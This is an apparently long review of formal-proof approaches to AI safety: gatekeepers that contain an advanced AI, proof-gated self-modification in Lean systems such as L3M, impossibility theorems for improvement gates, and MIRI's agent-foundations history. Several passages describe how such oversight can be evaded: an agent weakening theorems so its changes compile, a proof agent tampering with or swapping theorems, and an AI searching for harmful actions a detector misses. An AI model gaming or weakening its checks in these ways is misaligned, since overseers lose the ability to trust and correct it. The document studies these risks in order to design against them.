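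The experiment used one-layer networks and a very simple task, so it provides little evidence about whether the method could work on a modern language model. The method has been more useful for judging explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use because more accurate explanations lead to stronger guarantees and simpler ones lead to shorter proofs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead uses proof to guarantee that the part of a network an explanation identifies stays the same when the examples used to find it change. An explanation that is stable in this sense can still miss something important about the network.

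### Why nobody can yet prove that an AI has good goals

Local robustness, the property in many of the competition's tests, is easy to define. A classifier is locally robust around a picture if it gives the same label to every picture whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most ε. The definition uses only the network's numerical inputs and output labels. It compares those labels only with each other, so it doesn't require a definition of a stop sign.

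A test based on language lacks this simplicity. One of its networks is a filter that recognises when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. Another model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers reworded each question in several ways, then drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. A verifier can prove that the filter recognises every point in the box, but not that the next person's wording of the question will fall inside it.

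A proof that an AI has good goals would need a definition of "good" and a definition of a goal in terms of the network's weights, and nobody has the second. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a more modest requirement, that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything about the person who receives it, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes.

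A designer could train another network to detect harm and include its output in the specification. The verifier could then prove that the AI's actions never trigger the detector. But an AI that searches hard for actions that pass may find harmful ones that the detector misses. Gross and colleagues' method has the same limitation. It can give a guarantee about any score that someone can define formally, such as "picks the largest number".

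A gatekeeper avoids the problem because its specification describes the effects of actions and leaves out the AI's reasons for proposing them. Ammann says the approach is meant to contain an advanced AI and get useful work out of it without changing its goals. Even if the AI that proposed the power line repair wanted to cause a blackout, the larger line would still carry at most 460 megawatts, provided the model was right and nothing unusual happened.

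## Self-modifying systems with an outside gate

A gatekeeper can also control changes to the AI itself. The AI proposes a new version of part of its code, and an outside checker installs it only if it comes with a proof that it has a required property. The cake-baking robot could get its faster sorting routine this way, because the checker would only need a proof that the old and new routines always produce the same output.

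Few self-improving systems work like this. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, recent ones have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests, such as benchmark scores.

### Multiplication admitted, doubling refused

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a general design with three parts. The substrate is the system that changes. The proposer, which can be a person, a language model or a search program, suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. The gate is a small trusted program that checks the evidence, then accepts or rejects the change.

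Amin's main example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for a language like Lisp. The function comes first in an expression, so (+ 1 2) evaluates to 3, while (2 3 4) normally causes an error because 2 isn't a function. The interpreter stores its rule for applying functions as ordinary data, so a running program can replace the rule. Languages with this ability date from the 1980s, but they were very hard to reason about because a program could change what any expression meant.

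The gate accepts a new rule only with a proof that the rule is a conservative extension, meaning that it gives the same answer as the original rule wherever the original gives one. If a program proposes that a number in first position should multiply the numbers after it, the proof has two cases.

1. If the first item is a number, the original rule gives an error, so there is no answer to preserve.
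2. If the first item is anything else, the new rule hands the expression to the original rule, so the answer is the same.

The gate accepts this rule, so (2 3 4) now evaluates to 24, and (+ 1 2) is still 3. Another proposed rule would double every numerical result. It would change (+ 1 2) from 3 to 6, so no valid proof exists and the gate rejects it. The gate doesn't have to find this counterexample, because it rejects anything without a proof. In *lean-emerald*, Amin's Lean version of the example, a gate that accepts everything lets both rules through, and (2 3 4) then evaluates to 48.

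Amin also proved that ordinary programs keep their original answers after any sequence of changes that the gate admits. The parent agent couldn't give a guarantee covering all future changes for its successor. Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle here because every approved change in the Lean model contains its own proof.

The guarantee is quite weak. A rule that made (2 3 4) evaluate to 7 would also pass, because the original rule gave no answer for that expression. The guarantee also takes a lot of code for such a small example. *lean-emerald* has about 3,600 lines of Lean, and an earlier version had about 19,000.

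### Changing the gate through the gate above

The interpreter is itself a program that another interpreter runs one level up, and so on without limit. Each gate has a policy, the condition that a change must meet. The policy is data at the level above, so a program can also propose a new policy. That proposal must pass the gate one level up, whose own policy can change only through the gate above it.

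Amin's *lean-grey* examines when this is safe. It calls a policy sound if it admits only conservative changes, whatever rule is currently in use. If every policy in the tower and every available replacement is sound, then no program can break conservative extension at any level, and all the policies stay sound.

The tower isn't safe without this assumption. Under a policy that accepts everything, a program can install a rule that makes basic operations return 0. In one of the project's tests, the tower allows a policy that rejects everything to be replaced by one that accepts everything. Adding levels therefore provides no safety unless someone has established that the available policies are sound. Amin proved one realistic policy sound in Lean, from outside the tower. Amin suspects that no program inside the tower could verify the soundness of all its policies, but has not yet proved this.

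### Two working systems

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at Amazon that connects language models to files, networks and other tools. They wrote it in Lean, and its agents can extend it in Lean. For example, an agent that repeatedly reads through a folder to collect unfinished tasks can write those steps as a program and add it as a new tool.

The program's type lists the kinds of access the program uses. Lean's type checker rejects a program that fetches a web page without listing network access. L3M offers the program to the agent as a tool only if the agent already has every kind of access on the list, so agents can gain abilities without gaining permissions. Eisenach and colleagues proved several theorems about the checks that L3M runs.

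| What the theorem guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A file tool can't name a path that leads out of the agent's folders | Covers only the text of the path; L3M checks for misleading links when the tool runs |
| A new agent starts with no more authority than its parent | A person can grant it more later |
| A program that an agent writes uses only approved components | Covers only the components that the program names directly |
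| L3M can undo an agent's recorded edit to a file | Assumes that Git, which stores the old version, returns what it saved |

Eisenach and colleagues say that these theorems together don't prove a whole session is safe. Nothing guarantees that a new tool gives correct results, or that malicious Lean code can't do harm while L3M loads it. Users also have to trust Lean's compiler, Linux, Git and six small files of C code.

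An agent can also work on L3M's own source code. A change that breaks one of the theorems won't compile, but an agent could get around this by weakening the theorem. Eisenach and colleagues therefore want someone other than that agent to control the theorems and the tests.

The restrictions lowered L3M's success rate on 37 programming tasks with three attempts each. The rate was 41.7% when agents had an ordinary command line and no review, and 27.0% when they had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance. Letting agents write their own tools accounted for just one of the tasks solved under these restrictions.

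Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, apply the gate mainly to the agent's proofs rather than to its changes to itself. Their agent writes Lean proofs and can rewrite its own prompts, tools and working methods. A new version only has to pass basic tests showing that it runs. Code that the agent can't edit then re-checks every proof and ignores the agent's reports of success. The code also rejects proofs with gaps, blocks attempts to substitute an easier theorem, and reverses or rejects any tampering it detects.

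Over 15 generations, the agent improved from solving 12.7% of 244 test problems to solving 45.1%. Li and colleagues ran the experiment only once, and progress was uneven. A version from the ninth generation solved 11.9%, fewer than the original. The changes that lasted were mostly practical, such as checking that a lemma exists before using it and repairing a proof in response to Lean's error messages.

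The outside check shows that the solved problems have proofs, but it proves nothing about the modifications. The checking code has no correctness proof either. Later versions of the agent used a Lean command that runs compiled code instead of having the kernel check each step, so those proofs rely on the compiler too.

### A candidate that does the opposite

Neither system proves that a modification makes the agent better. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked whether any gate could always correctly judge if a modification is an improvement. Their gate is a program that reads the current program p and a candidate q, and always finishes with a verdict. It should accept q if and only if q is better than p. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever.

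Let p be a program that outputs 0, and suppose a perfect gate exists. By a standard theorem of computability, a program can use its own source code. So we can write a candidate q that runs the gate on p and q, then does the opposite of what the verdict implies.

1. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the gate should have refused it.
2. If the gate refuses q, then q outputs 1. It is better than p, so the gate should have accepted it.

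No such gate can exist. The proof is short and correct, and Moser and colleagues also formalised it in Lean. So moving the checker outside the AI doesn't remove self-reference, because a candidate can still refer to the checker.

The theorem rules out only a gate that never makes either kind of mistake. A gate that refuses everything, for example, never accepts a bad change. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to Rice's theorem from 1953, which shows that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. Their second theorem rules out even a gate that only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals, if the list contains any, and can read the code that generates the list.

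Making the gate random doesn't help, because a computer could work through every sequence of coin tosses and calculate which verdict is more likely. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, though this is no reason to think the person would judge better.

### What a proof-checking gate gives up

If its theory T is sound, a gate that requires a proof of improvement accepts only real improvements. But it has to refuse infinitely many others, because a computer could list every change the gate would accept by going through all possible proofs, while no computer can list all the real improvements and nothing else.

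Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives an example of a better program that the gate has to refuse. Let p search for a proof of 0 = 1 in T and output 1 if it finds one. Let q output 1 immediately. If T is consistent, p runs forever and scores 0, so q is better. But a proof in T that q is better would amount to a proof in T that T is consistent, which the theorem rules out.

This loss comes from requiring proof of a strict improvement. A gate could instead require proof that q is no worse than p. No program scores higher than 1, so a recorded run in which q outputs 1 would prove this. Under this scoring rule, the relaxed gate could accept every real improvement, along with some changes that leave the score the same.

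That solution works only when success can be seen after a finite time. No finite run can establish that a program will never cause a disaster. With that requirement, some safe programs have no proof of safety in T, so the gate must reject them. Steinhardt's answer, that an AI can try another modification, is reasonable here because the theorem doesn't show that anybody needs the rejected safe programs.

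In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses similar mathematics to reach a much stronger conclusion, that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving. The basis for this conclusion is that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether its safety will survive the next modification. But a gate can refuse any modification that lacks a proof and leave the old version running, so it doesn't have to predict the effects of every modification.

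Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem, because any adequate supervisor would be just as general and would need its own supervisor. This argument doesn't apply to a proof checker, which doesn't have to find the answer itself.

### Checking with a time limit

Moser and colleagues also describe a case in which a gate can be perfect. Every program has at most a fixed number of steps to output 1, and there are only a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then run each candidate until it finishes or reaches the limit, and pick one that scores higher than the current program. The candidate that does the opposite is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the gate inside itself, which takes longer than the limit allows, so it scores 0.

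The gate is now perfect only for the time-limited score. Suppose a program solves ten tasks but takes too long on each, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. An update makes it solve one task within the limit but give up on another, which raises the measured score to 1 and lowers the true score to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5. Every update met the gate's standard, and none involved deception. Occasional tests with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

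### Statistical gates and sound verifiers

A classifier is a kind of gate that needs fewer resources and predicts from a few measured features whether a modification is safe. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares such gates with verifiers that never accept an unsafe change. Its main assumption is that any features a safe change might have could also belong to an unsafe one. Under this assumption, a classifier can't accept safe changes without some risk of accepting unsafe ones.

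For the total risk over a long series of changes to stay finite, the risk at each step has to shrink. Scrivens proved that if the risk shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ, for some p greater than 1, the expected number of safe changes that the classifier accepts is also finite. Scrivens acknowledges that the proof doesn't cover some slower rates, such as 1/(n ln² n). A second result gives exact figures for a limited number of steps. If the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, a classifier that accepts one unsafe change in a million can accept at most about 87 safe changes in a million. Scrivens's verifier accepts about half of the safe changes.

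The verifier starts from one controller, such as a robot's, that someone has already shown to be safe. Suppose this controller always keeps the robot at least 1 metre from any obstacle, and changing its parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most 10d metres. Any change smaller than 0.1 is then safe, so the verifier accepts those changes and rejects all others.

This is a valid proof of safety, but the comparison exaggerates what the verifier achieves because it counts safe changes, whether or not they improve the system. The verifier also accepts only changes that stay within 0.1 of the original controller, so the system could go through a million versions without making real progress. Someone would have to verify a new starting point before the system could move beyond that limit.

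A classifier could also use the verifier's rule if it measured distance from the original controller, since the rule depends only on that distance. The contrast between classifiers and verifiers is therefore less fundamental than it looks. The impossibility theorem wouldn't apply to such a classifier, because no unsafe changes lie within 0.1 of the original, so safe and unsafe changes don't overlap there. The guarantee of safety comes from a proof that a region contains only safe changes. Without one, small risks at each step add up, as Yudkowsky and Fallenstein argued.

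Scrivens also tried the verifier on GPT-2, a small language model, counting a change as safe if it didn't make the model too much worse at predicting text. All 50 changes sampled from the accepted region were safe. But Scrivens used random trials to estimate the limit on how fast performance could change, then multiplied the estimate by five as a safety margin. The guarantee depends on that estimate, so unless the limit is proved, the method is only a well-designed test.

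### When the gate's theory has to grow

A system can get much better at finding acceptable changes while the range of changes its gate accepts stays the same. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) demonstrates this with small programs that take four true-or-false inputs. One operation combines inputs 1 and 2, another combines inputs 3 and 4, and a final one combines the two results. Each operation can be AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one input is true). The agent may change the first two operations, but the final one must remain AND.

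Suppose the task is to compute "1 and 2, or 3 and 4". When inputs 1 and 2 are true and the others are false, the answer should be true. But AND, OR and XOR all turn two false inputs into false, so the final AND also gives false. No search method can solve this task until someone changes the permissions. In a version with eight inputs and full permissions, learning from failed attempts reduced the average number of checks from 1,094 to about 10, but the agent could solve only the same 2,187 tasks.

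A gate's theory, T, sets a similar limit. If T can't prove that a change is safe, a better proof search won't get the change through the gate. The system might then propose a new gate.

A faster checker for the same theory needs only a proof that it accepts nothing the old checker would refuse. A new axiom can pass the same test if T proves that it leads to no new conclusions about programs, but such an axiom can only shorten proofs. To approve changes it couldn't approve before, the system needs an axiom that leads to new conclusions. The gate would then need a proof that the stronger theory is sound, which T can't prove.

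Amin's project *climber* handles this with a gate that relies on a stronger theory. It starts with a weak logic, T₀. A language model proposes new axioms, each with a Lean proof that the axiom is true, and Lean's kernel checks the proof. Amin proved in Lean that every theory built this way is sound. One such axiom is the reflection principle for T₀, which is supported by a Lean proof that T₀ is sound. Adding it lets the enlarged theory prove that T₀ is consistent.

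*climber* is a deliberately simple demonstration that takes only one step of this kind. T₀ can't prove its own consistency, but this is much less significant than Gödel's theorem because T₀ has no axioms about provability. Lean can prove each new axiom sound because its own theory is far stronger than T₀. The system's theory can therefore grow only as far as Lean can prove it sound, and Lean can't do that for a theory as strong as its own. Fallenstein and Kumar met the same limit with HOL.

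This reverses the descending chain of theories, in which each successor was weaker than its parent. Each new version can be stronger than the last, but all must be weaker than the theory of the outermost gate. A designer can leave a lot of room for stronger versions by making that theory very strong from the start. Neither of the working systems has needed to upgrade its theory. L3M rejects any program that adds an axiom to Lean's standard three, and Li and colleagues' agent can't change its checker.

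If a system did outgrow its outermost gate, people would have to decide whether to believe the new axiom. The AI could propose the axiom and argue for it, but letting the AI decide would defeat the purpose of the gate, because an inconsistent axiom would let it prove any change safe.

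## Which lines survived deep learning, and the competing explanations

When Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described tiling agents in 2013, few people expected the most capable AI systems of the next decade to be large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. This method, deep learning, now dominates the field. Some lines of research on proof have grown since 2013, and others have nearly stopped.

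A line of research can survive the shift to deep learning in four senses: people still work on it, funders still pay for it, researchers still prove new theorems, or engineers use it in real systems. It can survive in one sense without surviving in the others. Tiling, for example, has new theorems but no users. ARIA's gatekeeper programme has been well funded but hasn't produced a convincing demonstration.

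### MIRI's changes of strategy

MIRI was the main centre of research on agents that reason by proof, so its plans largely determined how many people worked on the subject. MIRI's 2024 strategy update recounts that Yudkowsky and two others founded the organisation in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. In 2013 it began to focus on agent foundations, the attempt to describe mathematically how an ideal agent would reason and decide. Tiling was one of the main topics.

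From 2017 to 2020 MIRI gave priority to a new programme that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that this programme had "largely failed". He was referring to the engineering programme, not the logic research, which MIRI had already stopped treating as its first priority. MIRI began to scale back its alignment research as a whole in late 2020 and 2021.

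In 2023 MIRI changed direction again, towards public communication and policy. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* explains that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt development of the most advanced AI. Deep learning contributed to the pessimism. Some staff took GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that dangerous AI might need few new algorithms, or none. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers put artificial general intelligence (AGI) nine years away.

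MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024. In the comments on MIRI's June newsletter, an employee wrote that leadership lacked "enough aggregate hope" in the work to keep supporting it, though the employee thought it was good that the work existed. MIRI had enough money for about two years at the end of 2024, so lack of money probably didn't force the decision.

### From one researcher to a new team

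Demski lost a job when the team closed. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) appeared a little over a month later, when Demski had not yet secured funding and had just started asking for donations on Patreon.

In a funding request drafted for December 2024, Demski wrote that nobody else from the earlier tiling work seemed to be continuing it, except for students Demski was about to supervise. Demski asked for $144,000 to cover a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $10,000 but turned down the main application, and Patreon brought in about $2,000 a month. One private donor was expected to give most of the money, about $100,000. Four students joined through a training programme called AI Safety Camp and helped improve Demski's next paper.

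Demski considered slow progress the biggest problem. Such abstract research often takes decades to find an application, while many people in the field expect superintelligence within a few years.

Work on tiling continued, although it had looked close to ending. Payor published the repaired chocolate-accepting program in 2025, and by September 2026 Demski had colleagues again. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni would join Gillen at Resolution, an organisation that aims to automate alignment research. One of the team's first projects continues Demski's work on trust, and another looks for better foundations for game theory. Gillen doubts that the research will be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and thinks efforts to delay superintelligence are generally more important.

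### The record elsewhere

Surveys of safety research give a rough idea of how active the other lines are. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* covers both gatekeepers and AI-written code that comes with proofs. It estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 100 people work on them full-time, and lists four recent outputs, including the vericoding benchmark. Shallow Review's *Theory* counts four papers on tiling agents and ten on agent foundations.

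Far more people work on guaranteed-safe AI than on tiling, although the two would seem to be doing equally well if judged by papers alone. Even the count of people leaves out most of the engineers who verify software, because they don't think of themselves as AI safety researchers.

Verified code has the best record by every measure. Engineers have flown a helicopter with verified components. Lean's official kernel has not been verified, but de Moura announced in October 2026 that Lean would also come with con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent. Neural network verification has a regular competition and steadily improving tools, but the tools can't handle networks as large as modern language models. Gated self-modification has a few working systems, such as L3M, although most self-improving AI still relies on statistical tests.

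Work on cooperation by proof has produced new theorems but has no known use in real systems. Someone whom the original paper credits with its main result commented on Ngo's history of the field, *What just happened?* (2026), that agent foundations has little connection to the AI systems companies are now developing. The commenter called agent foundations an "extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and left others to decide whether it deserves money.

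### What MIRI's logical work was for

Whether the logical work failed depends partly on what it was meant to achieve. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding of why an advanced AI would behave well. This meant knowing precisely what problem the AI was supposed to solve and why the actual system should solve it. The second part had to wait for a practical design, so their research agenda concentrated on the first.

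Like Yudkowsky, they compared this to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon supplied the idea Poe lacked when he described an ideal program that searches a tree of possible moves.

Soares and Fallenstein expected practical agents to reason under uncertainty, and described formal logic as a good starting point for studying how an agent could trust a more intelligent successor. They also thought an agent might need something close to formal verification for its most dangerous self-modifications, as engineers use formal methods for autopilot software.

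The agenda left out program verification. It described verification as crucial for reliable software, but a large community was already working on it. The agenda also treated AI as a harder problem. Engineers might verify that a military drone obeys rules of engagement, but an AI general running a whole war would have far more freedom to find unexpected strategies.

In *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, MIRI also said that proofs can't guarantee safety, taking its main example from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking a certain encryption system would require an efficient way to factor large numbers. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice, a possibility Rabin's security requirements had left out. Researchers later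 broke another "provably secure" system because its four-page proof contained a mistake. A definition of a friendly AI could be incomplete in the same way, and a proof about it could be wrong, so MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly".

Many readers still believed that MIRI wanted to build an AI and prove it safe. In October 2014, MIRI added a note to the post listing some passages that may have given them this idea. In 2008, Yudkowsky had written about "provably correct Friendly AI" and described provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modification as part of the only approach that looked precise enough to work.

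The post itself didn't help, because it summarised MIRI's message as "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." That would make proof necessary for safety, though not necessarily sufficient, which is a much stronger claim than that formal models clarify problems. A footnote softens this by suggesting that designers might only need to verify the top layer of an AI's control system. By 2017 Soares had taken a weaker position and didn't expect an advanced AI's code to need to be "literally proven-safe" before it was worth running.

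The misreading was understandable, but the research agenda supports MIRI's account of its aims. The logical work has had no success in certifying finished AI systems. It has done better at clarifying a problem, since Demski's theorems about probability still use the Vingean principle from the 2013 paper. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that have become basic to discussions of agency. An employee isn't a neutral judge, and this kind of influence is hard to measure. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020) summarized the public debate about "highly reliable agent design", which included MIRI's work on trust and decision theory. It found that even what the two sides disagreed about was unclear.

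### Five explanations

The first explanation is that proof moved outside the agent. A checker needs only the AI's output, so it works with any kind of AI. An agent that reasons by proof has to have a particular design, and companies built neural networks instead. Dewey foresaw this difficulty in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Much of Dewey's remaining hope for the research came from the chance that advanced AI would look very different from the machine learning of 2017. If this explanation is right, lines in which the agent reasons by proof should decline and outside checks should grow.

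Another possible explanation is that a line of research's survival depended more on whether people could specify what to prove than on who would use the proof. Nobody can define good goals in terms of a trained network's weights the way an engineer can define a sorted list. If so, research should do well where someone can write down what to prove, and stall where the theorem would have to describe goals, people or a complicated physical environment.

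A third explanation relies on Löb's theorem, which is an obstacle for an agent that has to trust its successor's proofs but not for an outside checker. The explanation predicts trouble only for Löbian tiling, since probabilistic tiling avoids the theorem and cooperation by proof benefits from it.

Language models may also have changed which research is practical by making proofs easier to write. If so, lines of research that needed large amounts of proof-writing should have grown quickly from about 2025, while those held back mainly by a lack of ideas, computing power or a model of the world should have changed much less.

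The last explanation is that funders wanted results sooner. If so, abstract theory would lose funding to research with visible products, whatever kind of proof was involved.

### Testing the explanations

The table compares each explanation's prediction with what happened. "Yes" means they match, and "unclear" means there is too little information about funding to judge.

| Line of research | What happened | Proof moved outside | Code is easier to specify | Löb's theorem | Cheap proofs | Funders in a hurry |
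|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Löbian tiling | Few new theorems since 2015, no use | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Probabilistic tiling | Nearly stopped in 2024, now has a small team; no use | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Cooperation by proof | New theorems, no use | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| Verified code | Rapid growth, real use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
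| Gatekeepers | Large budget, then a narrower plan | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Network verification | Steady progress on small networks | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
| Gated self-modification | A few working systems since 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Verified code matches all five predictions, so its success gives no reason to prefer one explanation to another. The two kinds of tiling and the gatekeepers are more informative.

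The timing counts against easier proof-writing as a general explanation of which lines survived. MIRI moved its main effort away from Löbian tiling in 2017, years before language models could write useful proofs, and engineers were verifying important software well before the models could help. Easier proof-writing explains why verified code has grown so fast since 2025, but software verification would have survived without it.

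Probabilistic tiling is a serious problem for the explanation based on Löb's theorem. It gave researchers a way around the theorem, which should have made the work more attractive, but by 2024 only one known researcher was still doing it. Fallenstein and others had also found several partial repairs for Löbian tiling by 2015, so the theorem hadn't completely stopped even that work. Löb's theorem also makes cooperation by proof possible, yet that has no more practical use than tiling.

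Löb's theorem still affected the direction of the research. Researchers spent years on repairs that an outside checker doesn't need, then turned to probability partly to avoid needing the repairs. But the theorem doesn't explain why so few people were interested in the result.

Gatekeepers avoid Löb's theorem and sit outside the AI, so under two of the explanations they should have done well. The difficulty of specification explains their record better. ARIA's programme has moved from power grids towards firewalls, whose environment is much easier to describe. Similarly, neural network verification has produced many proofs about local robustness and none about goals.

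This explanation never fails outright in the table, partly because it's flexible. "Easy to specify" is a matter of degree, so someone who already knows which research did well can easily conclude that its specifications were easier. Silva and colleagues found that even specifications for ordinary code are often too weak. The explanation also does little to explain why theoretical work on tiling declined. A theorem about tiling can use the letter G for the goal without defining it, so people can prove the theorem without a definition, though they need one to apply it.

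### Whether funders were really in a hurry

The grants fit the idea that funders preferred faster results. According to Ngo, Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was $500,000. The next year it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million, and OpenAI $30 million. MIRI received less than 10% of that year's safety funding.

Dewey gave mature research on highly reliable agents about a 10% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI, and this was a more important reason than speed. Dewey thought the research was unlikely to apply to real systems and saw more promise in training AI to reason from human examples and feedback. The agenda also had few supporters among AI researchers outside MIRI. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of the papers, and their responses suggested that the research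 would do little to reduce the risks compared with other technical work. Some reviewers found Fallenstein and Kumar's work on HOL novel and impressive, however.

Dewey still wanted to fund some of the research, because hardly anyone else would and it might matter. Dewey acknowledged that MIRI could have expanded with more money but thought its size was about right.

Soares replied that basic theory often proves useful in ways that nobody can trace to a particular failure in advance. Soares also pointed to a small choice by the designers of the programming language C, who decided in the 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. That choice still causes security holes. The example shows that early design choices can matter, but not that research on tiling would identify the important ones.

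Ngo blames prestige, arguing that Open Philanthropy relied on the judgement of AI researchers who didn't yet take advanced AI seriously and neglected the people who had warned about it first. Ngo now works on agent foundations and concedes that this criticism could look self-interested. Dewey's account partly supports the criticism, since outside researchers' opinions carried a lot of weight. But it is reasonable for a funder to ask experts whether a theory is likely to apply to their field, and these experts were right that MIRI's formal models didn't resemble the systems that companies later built.

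The clearest evidence of time pressure comes from researchers. MIRI closed its team while it still had money, largely because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time, and Demski and Gillen have the same worry about their own work. The fifth explanation would therefore be better if it focused on forecasts that advanced AI would arrive soon, which affected researchers as well as funders.

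### Cases that count against the first explanation

Proof as a model of an agent's reasoning and proof as an outside check were mostly pursued by different researchers, rather than by one group that gave up the first for the second. Milner was building proof checkers in 1972, and Soares and Fallenstein left program verification to others because it was already thriving. Verified code had its own researchers, funding and customers, so it never depended on the success of alignment theory.

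Most of the money that might have gone to agent foundations went to machine learning research rather than to proof checkers. Dewey preferred training AI on human feedback, and in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Ngo describes an approach, "pragmatic alignment", that grew up alongside the leading AI companies. Proof as a model of the agent's reasoning therefore competed mainly with research that didn't use formal proof.

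Placing a proof check outside the AI isn't enough to make it work. Gatekeepers still need an accurate world model, and network verifiers still can't handle very large networks. Both problems would be just as hard if the AI did the checking itself.

The continuing agent-side work also counts against the first explanation, though less than it seems to. Probabilistic tiling has a team again, but its agents estimate and maximise expected value instead of looking for proofs, so the people have lasted better than the original idea. Cooperation by proof is a clearer exception, because the agents in the new theorems still choose their actions by finding proofs, as they did in 2014.

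Such work can continue because it's cheap (Demski asked for $144,000 a year) and because a theorem about ideal agents doesn't become false when companies adopt a different kind of AI. It can become irrelevant, though, and people disagree about whether this has happened. A commenter on Ngo's history argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for simple theories like those of physics, so any theory of agents will need wildly unrealistic assumptions. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. But some fields still have no simple theory, as Ngo accepts.

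If AI makes proofs easier to produce, research that uses proof to model how an agent reasons could still make more progress. Gillen joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI can speed up theoretical research, and AI agents have already written most of Duclaux and colleagues' Lean proofs about programs that cooperate. But that project began with definitions that people had worked out years earlier. Tiling still lacks a realistic account of how an agent could come to trust its own judgement, so a person or an AI would have to work out which theorem to prove before an AI that is good at proving theorems could help.
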